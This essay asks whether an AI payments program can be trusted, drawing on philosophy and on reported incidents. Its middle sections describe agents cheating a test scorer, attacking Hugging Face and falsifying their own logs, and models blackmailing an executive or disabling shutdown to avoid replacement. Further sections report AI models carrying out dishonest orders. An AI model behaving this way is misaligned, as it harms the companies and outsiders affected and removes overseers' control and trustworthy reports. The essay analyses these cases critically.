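*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, is the best-known case against all this. They argued that people associate intelligence with a drive to survive and dominate because natural selection gave humans both. Yet even among animals, female orangutans are very intelligent and do not seek dominance. AI systems never had to compete for food or mates, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The payments clerk has rent and a cousin to think about as part of an evolved animal's life, and the program has no counterpart to either.

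In a public exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing that button, even though Russell gave the robot no survival instinct, hatred or desire for power. Zador objected that in a richer world people would retaliate, so attacking them would seldom be the best plan. Russell replied that his claim was only about the model as he had defined it.

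Russell's model refutes the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct to have a reason to protect itself. It does not show that this reason would often outweigh competing reasons in practice, because Russell left out nearly everything that might count against self-protection.

LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself and anyone can turn it off. The payments program would still have a reason, because new invoices keep arriving. LeCun also said that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. The 10-point deduction above is a safeguard of this kind. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write each one into the objective. For instance, a penalty for interfering with the switch would not stop the program from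 keeping its records in a form that nobody else could use, so that the company would always need to keep it running until the end of the month.

LeCun also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that competent people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems. It equally supports LeCun's view that people can replace a wrong objective afterwards. By then the dispute was no longer about evolution. LeCun accepted that machines could have instrumental subgoals but called them much weaker drives than built-in objectives. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, summed up the question as whether people can handle the mismatch between human values and a machine's objective. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that nobody in the exchange saw that they should have been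 arguing about how probable it is that seeking power would be optimal for a machine, or that a machine would learn to do it.

Machines might also acquire self-protective behaviour without calculating anything. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that when language models protect themselves in experiments, they are most likely reproducing a pattern from training text written by people with a survival instinct. If so, Zador and LeCun would still be right that the machines did not evolve, but the machines could have learned behaviour that evolution produced in people.

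Training can also turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that people want to shut down when its work is done. Steps towards shutdown are useful, so a flawed training process may reward the steps themselves, which gives the system an incentive to stay on and keep collecting rewards. The investor Albert Wenger, in *Why AI Consciousness Matters*, argues that goals don't need consciousness and traces them to selection, which acts on anything that copies itself with variations, including viruses. Companies select software in a somewhat similar way when they renew the programs they find hard to do without and drop the rest. A vendor could end up selling programs that are hard to switch off even though nobody designed them to be.

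### The zombie clerk

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. In the standard version, it is a perfect physical copy of a conscious human. If a clerk has been paying a cousin's fake firm for two years, a zombie copy of that clerk would set up the same firm and keep each payment below the amount that requires a second signature. It would give the auditor the same plausible answer about the supplier. It would feel no greed or relief, but the company would lose the same amount.

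The zombie clerk is not conscious, so it meets the first condition in the argument for the program, yet it steals anyway. A defender could insist that the zombie has no real desires, only processes that play the same role, but it would still be stealing from the company.

Many philosophers and scientists believe that anything organised exactly like a human being would be conscious, which would make zombies impossible. If they are right, a non-conscious machine must differ from a human embezzler somewhere in its organisation, but that difference need not be one that prevents theft. According to global workspace theory, for example, experience arises when a brain broadcasts information widely through a shared system. A machine without that broadcast could still choose payments by their effect on some goal. A defender of the program who rejects the example because zombies are impossible would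 therefore still have to show that whatever makes people conscious also makes them capable of theft, and the argument for the program includes no attempt to show this.

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and argues that the danger an AI system poses depends, to a first approximation, only on its intelligence. He quotes Russell's thought experiment about a reader who analyses a program's code and predicts that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the code also produces consciousness wouldn't change the reader's prediction. VanRullen is concerned with human extinction, but the same reasoning applies to code that releases payments.

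He allows two exceptions. Consciousness might make a machine safer by enabling empathy, which is part of the question of whether care needs feeling. Or some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, might depend on consciousness, so that non-conscious machines could never become very capable. This could help the defender if embezzlement needed those abilities and bookkeeping did not. But in the case as described, the program reads invoices as well as the human clerk does, and it needs much the same reasoning to spot an invented supplier as it would to invent one.

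The zombie clerk steals because it is a copy of someone who steals, which limits what it can show about real machines. Developers don't build payments software by copying embezzlers, and a real program may be more honest than any clerk the company could hire. The example shows only that this honesty would have to come from the program's goals and training, since a lack of feeling cannot guarantee it. If the program turned out to be conscious, the same code would still release the same payments. The company would have no new reason to distrust it, although it might have new obligations towards it.

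### Assigned goals and originated goals

A defender of the program can claim, more modestly, that it has only the goals people gave it, while the human clerk has ends the company never set, such as a new car or the cousin's solvency. Chai and Railton confirm that this is roughly true of today's AI agents. The people who operate them mostly specify the end goals, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and the systems choose only subgoals and plans. Humans and other natural agents also form and change their end goals.

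Formosa and colleagues argue that originating goals in the full sense requires much more than having preferences. An agent must generate and rank its own goals, and be able to examine and revise the values behind them. They compare current AI systems to people whose upbringing was so oppressive that others imposed all their values on them, except that the systems also lack the ability to question those values. Humans also get many of their goals from genes and parents, so on this account they differ from current AI systems mainly in being able to question and revise what they were given.

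The best remaining version of the argument for the program is that much of what tempts a clerk comes from life outside the office, and a program that cannot originate goals will not develop a desire for wealth. The company therefore doesn't need the checks on debts and relatives that it might make on a clerk.

A program may not pursue the goal that a company assigns it. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and in places with plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent acquired this goal because collecting keys had led to opening chests during training, not because anyone assigned it or because the agent arrived at it by reflection. Similarly, a payments program trained mostly on invoices from honest suppliers could learn to pay any invoice that looks familiar. It would work well as long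 as the invoices were real, but it would also pay a forged invoice that looked familiar.

Thorstad doubts that this will happen to more capable systems in any dramatic form. The clearest examples involve very simple programs, and a language model that has read widely can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people mean, but weaker evidence about how a program will act, because explaining the right answer in a conversation differs from choosing it in the middle of a long job.

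Even when the program has exactly the goal that the company intended, it chooses its own subgoals. Chai and Railton point out that this freedom makes agents useful, because the person giving the order cannot foresee every step. They add that it can also lead an agent to plan to prevent human intervention, deceive whoever is monitoring the system, or quietly divert resources. Russell's coffee robot, for example, had only the goal that he gave it. A company that wanted to exclude such subgoals completely would have to write out every step in advance, which would make the program an ordinary script rather than an agent.

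### Interests without experience

A minority of philosophers think that things could go well or badly for a program even if it feels nothing. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend this view in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They argue that some existing AI agents have beliefs and desires on many theories of what those are, and that on some leading theories of wellbeing this is enough for an agent's life to go better or worse. They claim only that this conclusion has a significant probability of being true.

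The view that a being can have wellbeing without having experiences gets much of its appeal from the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Suppose a business owner wants her partner to be honest, and the partner secretly cheats her for decades. She never finds out and never feels any worse, but many people think her life went worse than she believed. If wellbeing can change with no change in experience, it is less obvious that a being must have experiences to have any wellbeing.

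That conclusion does not follow immediately, because the business owner is conscious and the program is not. One could hold that nothing can be good or bad for a being that cannot experience anything, even if some things that are good or bad for a conscious being never affect its experience. Formosa and colleagues set a stricter condition for being a moral patient, a being to whom others can owe something. It must be able to register through conscious experience that its interests have advanced or suffered. It need not feel pleasure or pain, since a Vulcan with no pleasant or unpleasant feelings could still consciously notice that its plans had failed. They admit that their view needs more defence than they give it, and that it is in tension with the belief that people can owe something to an ecosystem.

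They think that a future machine without consciousness might weigh moral considerations well enough, across enough new situations, to count as a moral agent in a limited sense. They contrast such a machine with a toaster whose warning light comes on because its designers wanted to prevent burns. Their view allows that a payments program capable of this moral reasoning could have a duty not to defraud a supplier, even if nobody had any duty towards the program.

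If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, something that is not conscious can have a benefit of its own to pursue, and the argument for the program is wrong on this point. But this might not make the program a worse clerk. On a desire-based theory, the program benefits when it gets what it desires. If it desires that the company pay the right suppliers the right amounts, its interests match the company's more closely than those of any employee with rent to pay. If its desires are slightly different, its interests conflict with the company's. Either way, the company needs to know what the program's goals are, and it cannot learn this by settling whether they amount to interests. Whether the program has interests would matter more if the company wanted to retrain or delete it, since that might harm the program even though it could not feel the harm.

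## How AI agents have behaved when goals, rules and orders conflicted

Suppose the payments program has been told to pay every valid invoice by the last day of the month and never to pay one without a matching purchase order. On the last afternoon, an order is missing. The program could leave the invoice unpaid, ask someone about it, or enter a false order in the database. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 about AI agents in such conflicts suggests that the company should worry about forgery, contrary to the argument that it needn't because the program has nothing to gain.

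### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and return a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

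The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these targets. Within hours they worked out how to compute the flags. But under their instructions, any route other than the specified flaw would count as failure, and the agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their records to check. (Words like "believed" here describe what the agents wrote and acted on, and imply nothing about experience.) So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had already computed.

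The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Two thirds also wanted passwords or computing resources that might be useful later, as one would expect if almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. Twenty-one wanted to help other agents. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but overall the agents appear to have been trying to pass their test.

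Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it fell outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical reservations rarely changed what an agent did, but one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using its stolen access. A third asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher to request data. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent.

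No agent told a human, and an automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent even considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false entries. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but this is still worrying for a company that plans to supervise its payments program by reading the program's logs.

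About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards against hacking. The transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, so nobody can use them to estimate how often an isolated agent cheats. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days on its premises. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. Other copies of that model had joined the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

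### Were the agents only obeying?

Enrique Fernández-Macías, who writes about AI and work, argued in Social Europe in September 2026 that the agents had no goals of their own and were only obeying. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and his test for it is whether one can refuse a task because of one's own values or interests. About a third of the tasks were impossible, yet the agents kept working on them. He thinks real agents would have questioned such an assignment and, if they had broken out at all, would have done so to be free. He answers the objection that people also carry out absurd orders by saying that a person has to overcome something to comply, such as their judgment or discomfort, while these systems have nothing to overcome.

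The motives in the METR sample fit this reading fairly well. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, and they were interested in the scorer because of the test OpenAI had given them. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) similarly attributes the incident to faulty tasks combined with training that rewarded only a captured flag and taught the models never to give up. That would make it another case of a system trained on what its developer could measure instead of what the developer wanted. But the METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation has less support than the account of what the agents did.

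Still, "obedience" is an odd word for this behavior, because the agents spent days trying to get around an explicit instruction about which flaw to use. They broke that rule in pursuit of the score. An agent can obey its goal while disobeying nearly everything else its principal said. If the payments program forged an order so that an invoice could go out on time, the company would hardly call it obedient, even if it did so only to meet its assigned goal.

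The agents also did things that made their own tasks harder. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help other agents fool the scorer. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted in *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident* (Weiß, 2026), finds this the most disturbing part. As far as anyone knows, the agents' payoffs did not reward helping the group, and he doubts that game theory has an explanation.

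Fernández-Macías thinks the word "sacrifice" is misleading because, he argues, these systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves and their developers had trained them to help each other. The transcripts partly support him. The agents that organised the experiments mostly recruited others with little computing budget left. Many volunteers had also already seen their flag by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents had little to lose, so Gans probably overstates the puzzle. But that does not explain why they wanted to help at all. Training to cooperate might explain it. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some, but the investigators did not look into it.

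If training did instil a habit of helping other agents, it is unclear whether helping them cheat still counts as pursuing an assigned goal. If "assigned" means what somebody told the program to do, the claim that these systems only pursue assigned goals is false in this case, because OpenAI did not ask for the help with cheating. If "assigned" also covers whatever training produces, no behaviour could ever count against the claim. Employers should care mostly about the first meaning, because they write the instructions and do not see the training.

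The agents that refused are a more direct problem for Fernández-Macías, since refusal is his own test of agency. He replies that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, so the refusals were statistical variation rather than principle. That is too quick a conclusion, because no two agents had read the same messages or reached the same point in their task, and they might have acted differently for those reasons. People are inconsistent too, and we would not usually conclude that a clerk who turned down one bribe and took another had no values. To tell principle from chance, someone would have to put the same model in the same position many times and then change the ethically relevant details. The METR investigators could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

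Among the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Refusals this rare give an employer little protection, whether or not they were principled.

Writers also disagree about what "agency" means. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, which retells the incident for general readers, defines it as the initiative to act. The agents had plenty of agency by this definition and none by Fernández-Macías's, though both descriptions fit the same transcripts. An employer has to worry about initiative because it takes a program outside its instructions.

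LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, thinks that models behave as though they had goals of their own. The main example in its *Goals Without Authors* is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that diverted the company's computing power to mining cryptocurrency without authorisation. This looks more like a worker pursuing private ends than anything in the Hugging Face case does. But the agent may have been gathering resources for its task, in which case the example shows an unexpected subgoal rather than a new end.

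Fortunato (2026) offers another explanation in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*. He argues that no single model explains what the group did, because each step was rational for the agent that took it. He compares testing models one by one to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when regulators examined individual banks but neglected the financial system. The investigators likewise think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have achieved alone. If a company ran a copy of its payments program in every branch and the copies could exchange messages, testing one copy by itself would not reveal this kind of risk.

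Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to describing the agents' behavior as cheating or hacking. He says that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators were too ready to repeat an industry story about powerful machines. He is right that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but this explains only how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they did it after noting that it was out of scope. Even a company at fault for poor restrictions would want to know which agents will take advantage of them.

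### Threats of replacement and shutdown

According to the argument in the previous section, a program with invoices to pay has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for such behaviour in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). They gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the company has moved away from the goal it originally gave the model, and the model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

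This version puts two pressures on the model at once, so the researchers also tested them separately. Blackmail still occurred when the model faced replacement but its goals didn't conflict with the company's. When the goals conflicted but the model faced no threat, models still acted against the company by leaking confidential documents to an outsider. With neither pressure, blackmail almost disappeared.

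The finding about conflicting goals matters more to an employer than the widely reported blackmail, because companies often change their policies. A payments program with a standing goal of paying small suppliers quickly might work against a new finance director who wanted to hold on to cash, even if the program's own survival were not at stake.

The blackmail is harder to explain by the argument about invoices when the models faced only replacement. If the successor would do the job equally well, a model gains little for its goal by staying. The models may have doubted that it would, or they may have been reproducing what characters do in stories about threatened machines, as *Existential Indifference* suggests. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but neither requires the models to fear death.

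The scenarios were very artificial. The researchers placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails and left the model few other ways to achieve its goal, which made blackmail an obvious option. They also said they had not seen such behavior in real use. In another test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. Staged tests may therefore understate the danger, but the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

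A different objection to experiments on shutdown is that the instructions were unclear. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown, sometimes after being told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if problems remained unsolved, it stopped interfering. In a larger study later that year, Palisade confirmed that the wording made a big difference, but found that some models sometimes resisted despite explicit instructions.

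This is good evidence against a stubborn drive to survive, since such a drive should not vanish when someone clarifies the priorities. It is less reassuring about work, because employers rarely rank their instructions and discover most conflicts between them when something goes wrong. A human clerk told both to finish the month's invoices and to leave at five would probably guess which mattered more, or ask. Without a clear ranking, some of the models put finishing the task ahead of letting people switch them off.

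Newer models do better in staged tests, but the tests have become harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in scenarios like the blackmail one, but that it often said it seemed to be in a test.

The agents of July 2026 are therefore a useful comparison, because nobody had designed their situation to provoke self-preservation. Some agreed to experiments described in one message as "permadeath". Those that hesitated mostly wrote about their unused computing budget and their chances of passing. One agent with a large budget worried that ending its run early would end its chance of passing, then agreed when others pressed it. Another proposed a risky kind of experiment but dropped its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

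The agent that started the message board behaved as if it valued staying in operation only as a means of finishing the task. When it met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, it sent over its notes so that the newer agent could take over the research. This was not a hard test, though, because the older agent could share its notes without stopping. Wijk and colleagues also relied on what agents wrote about themselves, and an agent that calls its sacrifice rational may have reached the decision in some other way.

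### Orders to cheat

At Hugging Face, agents broke rules their principal had set. A company also has to worry about workers who carry out a principal's dishonest orders. If a finance director tells the payments clerk to approve invoices from a relative's firm, the clerk's refusal may be the company's best protection.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared people with machines in this position across 13 studies with over 8,000 participants. Most of the studies used a game in which a participant privately sees a die roll and reports it for money, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a 6 earns 60.

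*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a reporting task. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and several language models. Both the people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions in over 96% of cases. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, people followed them 42% of the time and GPT-4 did so 93% of the time.

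In a second game, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax to the Red Cross. People carried out fully dishonest instructions 26% of the time and GPT-4 did so 61% of the time. If the finance director gave ten dishonest orders and the rates from the die-roll game applied, a human clerk would carry out about four and GPT-4 about nine. Nobody knows whether those rates apply to invoices, where the sums are larger and a clerk might lose the job for refusing or go to prison for complying.

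The people in these studies could earn a bonus for following the instructions, but many refused to cheat even though refusing meant giving up money. Defenders of the program blame dishonesty on self-interest, which in this case was a reason to obey the dishonest order. GPT-4 was offered no bonus and cheated because someone asked it to.

Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by moral cost, the inner resistance a person must overcome to do what they think is wrong. In their view, people feel this resistance when they cheat for someone else, and machines do not. Fernández-Macías made the same point about the Hugging Face agents when he said they had nothing to overcome. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiments did not measure moral cost in people or test whether machines lack it.

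Some of the results do not fit a simple version of the explanation that machines comply because nothing holds them back, which implies that all models should comply about equally, whatever the kind of cheating. With the most dishonest die-roll instructions, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4, like people, was much less willing to cheat on tax than on dice. The researchers suggest that the tax game reminded the models of well-known norms. A model can evidently behave more or less reluctantly whether or not it feels reluctance, and developers can train it to refuse. If a model turned out to be conscious, the explanation might need to change.

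Written warnings also reduced compliance with requests to cheat. The researchers tried three, ranging from a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair to the explicit statement "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They added each one either to the developer's standing instructions or to the end of the user's message. The explicit prohibition in the user's message worked best and cut compliance sharply. General reminders did less, and all the warnings affected GPT-4 more than the newer models. This is awkward for a company because somebody must foresee each kind of cheating and specifically forbid it, and the warning works best in the message written by the person who may want to cheat.

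### What delegating did to the people giving the orders

The same research found that handing the task to a machine could make people less honest. In the first study, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or had a machine report for them. Some instructed the machine by writing a rule for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, one honest and two dishonest to different degrees. A third group only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

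| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| In person | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for a machine | about 50% |
| By setting a goal for a machine | about 15% |

A second study of 801 people let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

The researchers think a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can't avoid knowing what they have done. The finance director might hesitate to tell a program to approve invoices without orders, but be comfortable telling it to clear the backlog by Friday. Vagueness may not be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by 20 percentage points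 among people who had to spell out every rule, which the researchers had not expected.

These results do not show that people are more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a colleague. When participants wrote to both in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll game were dishonest, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. The difference in the tax game was small, with participants wanting machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and people to declare 85.0%. The larger danger is that machines accept kinds of instruction that few employees would, such as a setting on a dial.

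In a supplementary study, people choosing an agent to report for them saw how various human and machine agents had reported in the past, and they preferred the dishonest ones. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A manager who wants improper payments made might therefore choose a program for the obedience its vendor advertises.

The stakes in these games were a few cents, and players could not collude or build up a working relationship. The percentages also describe models from 2023 (GPT-4) and 2024 (the other three), not the agents a company would use in 2026.

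The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt that newer models are free of this problem. In the dice experiments, the most effective safeguard was an explicit rule about the particular task, placed where the model would read it. The agents in July 2026 had such a rule. They read it, discussed it at length, and looked for ways to appear to have followed it. Unlike the models in the dice game, they had hours or days to work and other agents to help them, and they may have been trained in ways that rewarded persistence. A payments program that works on its own for a month may have more in common with them than with a model that answers one message about a die.

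## Trust and reliance

Suppose the company has run the payments program for a year, and the program has made fewer bad payments than any clerk the company ever employed. The company has good reason to rely on it. People who favour the human clerk would still deny that the company can trust it. Whether they are right depends on what trust requires beyond reliance.

The usual test for telling trust from reliance is whether a failure would betray someone or only disappoint them, as a broken alarm clock does. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrated the difference with the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they would have had the wrong time, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his habits for their sake.

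People can still rely on others after they stop trusting them. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but neither is trust. Similarly, a company that has caught one clerk stealing can hire an auditor and count on the next clerk's fear of the auditor.

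The test concerns which reaction would be appropriate, not what people actually feel, since people get angry even at printers. It also needs care when applied to people. A clerk who misses the deadline because of a car accident has betrayed nobody, even if the company trusted that clerk completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend a teenager the car, hoping to teach responsibility. They half expect the teenager to abuse their trust, so "betrayal" may be the wrong word if that happens. The test works well enough in ordinary cases, but it doesn't explain why the clerk's theft is a betrayal and the program's bad payment is not.

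### What trust might add

For Baier, trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill towards us, and so accepting that they could harm us if they lacked it. A company trusts its clerk insofar as it counts on the clerk wishing it well, rather than on audits or the clerk's fear of prison, which are forms of mere reliance. Most employers do some of each. A program that feels nothing seems to wish the company neither well nor ill, unless there can be care without feeling.

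Baier thought that trustworthiness required more than goodwill. A babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, because nobody put the babysitter in charge of the walls. A payments program would make the same mistake if it renegotiated a supplier's contract to save the company money. Other philosophers doubt that goodwill is even necessary, since people trust strangers without assuming they have any.

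In 1996 Karen Jones added the condition that the thought of someone counting on them should move trustworthy people to act. Suppose the finance director tells the clerk that she will be away all week and is counting on the clerk to catch anything odd. If the clerk reads the invoices more carefully for that reason, Jones's condition is met. The director's message might also change what a program does, since GPT-4 cheated less in the dice experiments when a message prohibited misreporting. But Jones requires the worker to treat the director's dependence itself as a reason to act.

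Jones later gave up the idea that trust requires goodwill but kept the idea of responsiveness. In her later theory, trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a compelling reason to do it. They might act out of love, duty or conscientiousness, but they cannot be indifferent. The program could meet this standard more easily than Baier's, because a program could be built to give a lot of weight to people's dependence on it. Someone who thinks nothing can matter to a program will reply that it is still indifferent.

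Richard Holton argued that trust differs from mere reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. To trust people is to rely on them while treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed. The company's owner could take this attitude towards a program, but Holton's theory does little to help her decide whether she should. Suppose she felt betrayed by the zombie clerk's thefts and then learned that the clerk had never had an experience. She might feel foolish for having been fond of the clerk, but it would still have lied to her every month, and it isn't obvious that she should stop feeling betrayed.

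Katherine Hawley objected to Holton that her partner could come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, and could treat her as a responsible person, even though she has never agreed to cook. If there is no dinner one evening, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed. Hawley concluded that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will meet it. Their motive doesn't matter, so a clerk who pays the right suppliers only out of fear is trustworthy in this respect, because that is what the clerk took on.

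A program's lack of motives therefore does not disqualify it from being trusted on Hawley's theory, but it may have no commitments. She allowed that a commitment can be implicit, unwelcome or part of a role, but filling a role is not enough to create one. An alarm clock has the role of ringing at seven, and nobody thinks it has committed itself to anything. A program that tells a supplier it will pay by Friday, and then keeps track of the date, is less like a clock. Whether its message is a commitment or only a forecast probably depends on whether anyone can hold the program to it. If nobody can, the company that sent the message through the program has made the commitment.

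Andrew Kirton uses a shipwreck as a counterexample to Hawley. An enlisted man in the water trusted the navy's rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed. A company may also want to trust its clerk to break a rule, for instance by disobeying a finance director who orders a payment to a relative's firm. GPT-4's readiness to carry out dishonest instructions suggests that this kind of trust would be badly misplaced in some programs, whichever theory of trust is right.

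### Self-interest as a reason to trust

Russell Hardin's theory is the most relevant to the argument for the program, because it bases trust on self-interest. Hardin argued in 2002 that one person can trust another who wants their relationship to continue and therefore takes the first person's interests into account. He called this encapsulated interest, because the trusted person's interests come to include the other's.

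Suppose the clerk's job is worth 5,000 a year more than the best alternative, and the clerk expects to keep it for six years. If the clerk would certainly lose the job for stealing but face no other penalty, a theft pays only if it brings in more than 30,000. For any smaller sum, wanting to keep the job gives the clerk a reason to protect the company's money. On Hardin's theory, the company therefore has grounds to trust the clerk with small invoices and weaker grounds with large ones.

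If the program has no interests, it has no interest in keeping its job, or any other interest that could come to include the company's. Hardin accepted that this rules out trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) quotes him as saying "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". He meant even an automaton designed to discover his interests and try to serve them, though he thought he might come to rely on it heavily. On Hardin's theory, then, the lack of self-interest offered as a reason to trust the program makes trusting it impossible.

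A defender of the program and Hardin can agree about the clerk in the example, whose self-interest is a reason to steal 40,000 but also a reason not to steal 400. The defender is considering the large theft, and Hardin is considering the small one.

If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that a program can have interests without experiences, then under Hardin's theory such a program could qualify for trust, but only if it valued its continuing relationship with the company. Valuing that relationship would also give it a reason to resist replacement. In Anthropic's experiments, some of the models that faced replacement resorted to blackmail.

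The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hardin describes reliability instead of trust. Its example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He wants the relationship to continue and takes most of their interests into account, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Illingworth wrote that a company can count on an employee's mortgage, career and conscience. If the encyclopedia's objection is right, the mortgage and the career are reasons to rely on the human clerk, and only the conscience could be a reason for trust.

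### The argument that AI can only be relied on

Ryan used theories like these to argue that nobody can trust AI. He lists five things that may go into trusting someone to do a job: confidence that they will do it, belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and the right motive. People can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But in Ryan's view only a full moral agent can betray anyone, and AI lacks the goodwill and responsibility that the right motive requires.

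Ryan argues that trust is more than a prediction of performance, because people sometimes trust those with poor records, as when enemies who have broken earlier agreements sign a peace treaty. This argument is not decisive, because a government that signs may still be predicting that the other side will comply, based on its empty treasury instead of its record. Ryan's stronger argument uses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable something is, but need not agree about whether to trust it. By this measure, people only rely on the program, since two accountants with the same error figures would have little left to disagree about except how much risk the company should take.

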